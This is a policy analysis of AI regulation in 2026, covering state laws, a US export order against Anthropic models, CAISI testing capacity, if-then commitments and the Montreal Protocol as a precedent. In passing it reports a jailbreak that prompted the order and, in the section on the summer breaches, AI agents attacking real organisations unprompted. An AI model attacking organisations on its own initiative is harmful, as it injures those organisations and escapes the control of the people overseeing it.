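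Under California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, developers assess the risks of their own models and decide whether to release them. A large developer must publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can block a model.

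The California law also requires the developer to follow that framework, so breaking a promise in it to halt training at some threshold is a violation. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The state may therefore be unable to enforce the promises that people argue about in public.

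New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 has the same core requirements, according to a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined that blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

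US federal testing of AI models is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut that period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

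| Law or programme | Who produces the evidence | Who may act on it | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | European Commission | Yes, by a request backed by fines | Not expressly |
| California and New York laws | The developer | State attorney general, through penalties | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |
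| US executive order | Government testers, if the developer agrees | The developer | No | No |
| US export controls | Anyone | Commerce Department | Yes, for foreign users | No, but they can bar foreign staff from using a model |

None of these limits takes effect automatically when someone finds a danger, and in all but one case an official or a company has to decide whether to act. The exception is the EU's computing threshold, which imposes duties without any debate about a model's abilities, but the number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to danger.

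### An order issued within days

The power in the last row of the table was the first the US government used, although Congress did not design it for AI risk. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* called the order "tantamount to a blanket ban".

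Masnick (2026) wrote on the technology site Techdirt that a jailbreak prompted the order, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about it. Evidence like this is easy to act on because anyone who knows the jailbreak can test it. The government responded within days, whereas the outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports had taken months.

However, nobody had announced in advance which finding would lead to such an order, or what Anthropic would have to show to get it lifted. The order also fitted the problem badly, since a jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners. More than 30 people from industry and universities asked the government to lift it, citing international competition and the need to patch weaknesses in computer networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*). Mythos was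 good at finding such weaknesses, so the order took a useful tool away from defenders too.

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concluded that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model, and that a later administration can easily undo anything the current one sets up by executive action. Hendrix (2026) argued in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Washington had no plan for such cases. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory tests and for the government to have the power to block models that failed them.

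The order shows that a government can act quickly on evidence when it already has the legal power to do so. It is a poor model for if-then commitments, though, because a developer can't prepare safeguards for a threshold that nobody has stated. A company may also become less willing to report a flaw in a partner's model, or to look hard for flaws in its own, if that could lead to a sudden ban.

### Tests that have to keep pace

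OpenAI's June blueprint would make testing, now voluntary, compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI has the expertise to run it. CAISI would evaluate each model before release and recommend safeguards but could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

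Khan concluded that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. It constrains them least when CAISI is busiest, because the model ships if the regulator is overloaded. She thought publicity and legal liability would be enough for most risks, but she called this the weakest point in the design for catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological weapons attack.

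A draft bill in the House of Representatives implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended at least $84 million. Khan expected the agency to run short of specialists before computing power, because testing a model takes far less computation than training one and AI companies can outbid a government for staff.

AI-run assessment could ease that shortage, and OpenAI suggested using AI to help build up independent assessment. Suppose, for illustration, that CAISI has 40 specialists who each work 44 weeks a year, and that each test takes 80 specialist-weeks. CAISI would then have 1,760 specialist-weeks a year, enough for 22 tests.

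| Case | Models that need a test each year | Specialist-weeks per test | Tests the agency can do | Models released untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 30 | 80 | 22 | 8 |
| AI halves the specialists' work | 30 | 40 | 44 | 0 |
| AI halves the work, and developers release twice as many models | 60 | 40 | 44 | 16 |

In the last case, AI has doubled what the agency can do, yet the same 27 percent of models are released untested because the developers have AI too. That share falls only if AI speeds up testing more than it speeds up releases. The agency could also save effort by testing only models much stronger than their predecessors, which OpenAI's blueprint allows through thresholds for retesting.

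A faster agency would still lack accepted tests for two of the dangers the blueprint covers, recursive self-improvement (RSI) and loss of control. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop these tests with the companies it measures. Khan warned that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". AI systems can run a benchmark thousands of times, but that doesn't help if the benchmark leaves out the danger. CAISI would probably also have to rely on models made by the companies it tests, or on weaker ones.

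Definitions could take years to settle. Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. She also worries that Congress could override state laws on the same risks, as OpenAI wants, before the federal tests exist. California's duties would then disappear with nothing yet in place to replace them.

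Khan suggests two changes that would matter at least as much as faster testing. First, a missed deadline could extend the wait for a limited time instead of allowing the release, which would give developers a reason to want a well-staffed agency. Second, since there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them itself instead of certifying a new industry of private assessors paid by the developers. AI assistance strengthens the second suggestion because it would let a small public team cover more models.

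### After the breaches

The breaches of summer 2026 were stronger evidence than a jailbreak, because AI agents attacked real organisations unprompted. The federal government's best-known responses were a non-binding agreement and a channel for talks with China.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies police themselves under the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that it also recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. He welcomed such initiatives but warned that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής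 της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

Four days before the accord, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. Neither imposes any limits, though the incident channel could give each country a little of the information about its rival that it needs to show restraint. The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid capability growth and to prepare ways to check compliance.

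Trump's main argument against strict rules is that they would slow American progress and let China catch up. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, made the same argument against a federal testing body in August. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices notorious for their queues, and said models would wait in line for tests. He also expected large companies to benefit, because they could afford to comply with the rules and new competitors could not.

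The queue is a real risk if no model can ship until the agency finishes testing it, and it is the opposite of the problem Khan found in OpenAI's plan. Faster, AI-run testing would help with both, shortening Sacks's queue and letting fewer models through Khan's loophole. Competition with China would remain an argument for avoiding limits even when the evidence is good.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive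 federal rules exist.

Congress had passed none of this by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected the politics to change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, though the White House could still be unreceptive to a bill. If limits follow, the election will have contributed at least as much as any test result.

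### How much evidence is enough

In May 2025, Sacks objected that fears about superintelligence and job losses were legitimate but "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". This was the usual argument against early regulation. Its proponents wanted strong evidence of harm before governments imposed costly rules. They argued that nobody could know which rules would help, and that bad ones might protect large companies or hold back useful technology.

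The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 countries support, described the problem governments face in January 2025 as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their rules may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared when a danger appears, and it may be too late to prevent the harm. AI makes the dilemma worse because new abilities can appear suddenly.

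In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill. His veto message said the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but it also called for rules that drew on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, a less strict bill that mostly requires companies to disclose information. That is a sensible compromise because it produces evidence at modest cost, but it doesn't settle what the state should do once it has that evidence.

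Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argued that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, and that industries such as tobacco had used calls for more research to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own models. The paper therefore recommended that governments begin with rules designed to produce evidence, such as requirements to document risks and allow outside scrutiny.

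This argument is strong against people who ask for evidence but oppose the rules that would produce it, and weaker against someone who accepts disclosure but doubts a particular limit. Reporting requirements can be cheap and easy to repeal, while a licensing agency is expensive and hard to abolish.

Governments can agree on responses before the evidence arrives. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora, Choi and colleagues, 2024) called for a blueprint that maps conditions, such as specific capabilities or demonstrated harms, to candidate policies. The newsletter Transformer noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. The approach is evidence-based because no costly rule takes effect until the evidence exists, and it does not require waiting for a catastrophe. It is also useful for anyone who says they want evidence to specify what finding would change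 their mind.

Transformer described three views on how such commitments should be enforced: companies could enforce their own voluntarily, governments could require companies to write commitments and keep them, or governments could write the commitments themselves. It preferred the second, because companies under competitive pressure ignore voluntary promises and nobody yet knew enough to put specific thresholds into law. California's 2025 law roughly follows this approach. Its weakness is that a company can commit to less in what it writes for the state than it promises elsewhere, as Anthropic's second framework shows.

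The best argument for passing at least the framework early is that legislation takes a long time. Transformer describes a hypothetical legislature that starts work when a model crosses a tripwire and takes 24 months to pass a law. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold in that time. AI-produced evidence could shorten the assessment before the legislature starts work, but not the 24 months it takes to pass the law.

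The Institute for Progress applied the idea of if-then commitments to automated AI research in 2026. It found the evidence on acceleration mixed, partly because Epoch AI's independent benchmarks had shown no recent speed-up by August. It still wanted the government to identify which research activities would pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Past a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or to products that spread existing AI more widely. Such a rule could win over sceptics for the same reason as the first if-then commitments. The institute also feared that a government without a plan would respond to a crisis with cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

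### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei proposed writing triggers and responses into federal law. His outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the waiting period) and "pacing the frontier".

Two of the principles would change who acts on evidence. According to InfoCom, the risk assessments would cover a company's internal training and use of models as well as their release, so evidence would exist before a model helps to build its successor. Under the last principle, the government could block training or deployment when a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. Anthropic's June framework focused on blocking or reversing releases. A power to block training would go beyond the EU and American laws described above, and it would amount to an if-then commitment that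 a government enforces.

Amodei wants federal law to be a floor, so that states can set stricter rules. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they have complied with the law, so they still have a reason to be careful about dangers that no test covers. He answers the argument about China by asking the government to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to the country and cut off its remote access to data centres. He thinks this would widen the American lead and give companies room to go more carefully.

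Altman and Brockman published a proposal for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They write that their proposed limits on superintelligence could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They would also make developers prove that their safeguards are sufficient before each capability threshold, which neither California's law nor OpenAI's June blueprint requires.

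But they name no agency, law or number. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but don't suggest how to make that decision, and they accept that applying the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. The most important detail is who judges the safeguards. In June OpenAI wanted CAISI to have no power to block a release. If that is still its view, a developer could fail to show its safeguards were sufficient and carry on anyway.

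The best argument for a shared threshold is that it would keep cautious companies from losing ground to their rivals, provided that everyone measured capability the same way. OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it is making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

Critics of Amodei's proposal doubted both Anthropic's sincerity and the method. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the essay but said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October. He said the draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. That trigger would rule out Karnofsky's buffer, since evidence of imminent catastrophe may come too late for any safeguard to help.

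Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulating models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Companies would then, they argued, continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz worried that a company could easily game a compulsory risk report, and he could not see what would give the tests any force.

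Their objection applies to any limit that waits for evidence, even when AI produces more evidence. It is strongest for the most capable models, where a test that finds no danger proves little. The alternative, a ban, needs less measurement but still some. To enforce the Sanders and Casar bill, an official would have to decide when a system surpasses human intellectual abilities, and developers would dispute that finding as they dispute others.

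### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

Governments have tied limits to scheduled reviews of evidence before. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. NASA's satellites had recorded it too, but the software that processed the data had flagged the lowest readings as probable errors. Automated systems used to screen evidence of danger could make the same mistake.

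Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The first agreement was modest and required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Its authors expected to revise it, so they included a procedure for doing so:

1. At least every four years, the member countries must assess whether the limits are adequate.
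2. Before each assessment, panels of experts report on the state of the evidence. There are now three, on the science of ozone, the environmental effects, and technology and economics.
3. The members may then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they can't agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others.
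4. The new limits bind every member after six months, without a fresh round of ratification.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments must receive evidence from the treaty's assessment panels and meet to consider it, and a reluctant minority can't block the result. Members used this procedure quickly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The panels cannot impose a limit, so even this treaty has no automatic trigger. The *International AI Safety Report* resembles the panels' work in some ways, but no treaty obliges any government to meet and vote after it comes out.

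The comparison fails first on timing. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 4,000-fold between assessments four years apart. AI systems could help an expert panel report every month, but capability would still grow 2.8-fold during the six-month wait before a new limit takes effect. Members of an AI treaty would need to agree on limits beforehand, and the panel would decide only whether a model had reached them.

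Measurement is also much harder for AI than for CFCs. A tonne of CFCs is the same in every country, and chemists can calculate how much ozone it destroys, while METR's estimates of one model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. Anyone with the right instruments can detect CFC emissions by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Nobody can detect a training run that way. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and the AI industry to develop tools for checking compliance, including a fully verifiable data centre, but such tools are still at an early stage.

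Chemical companies such as DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, so a global ban threatened one product line and created a market for another. AI developers would have no such substitute to sell if governments limited the most capable AI, although they could still earn money from their existing models. Armies and intelligence agencies also never depended on CFCs as they may come to depend on AI.

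The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions might transfer better to AI. They limited trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to join. A handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips, so the governments that control their exports could allow sales only to countries that accept limits and inspections. For now, Amodei and others want export controls to keep China behind, and a country that can't buy the chips on any terms has less reason to accept inspections.
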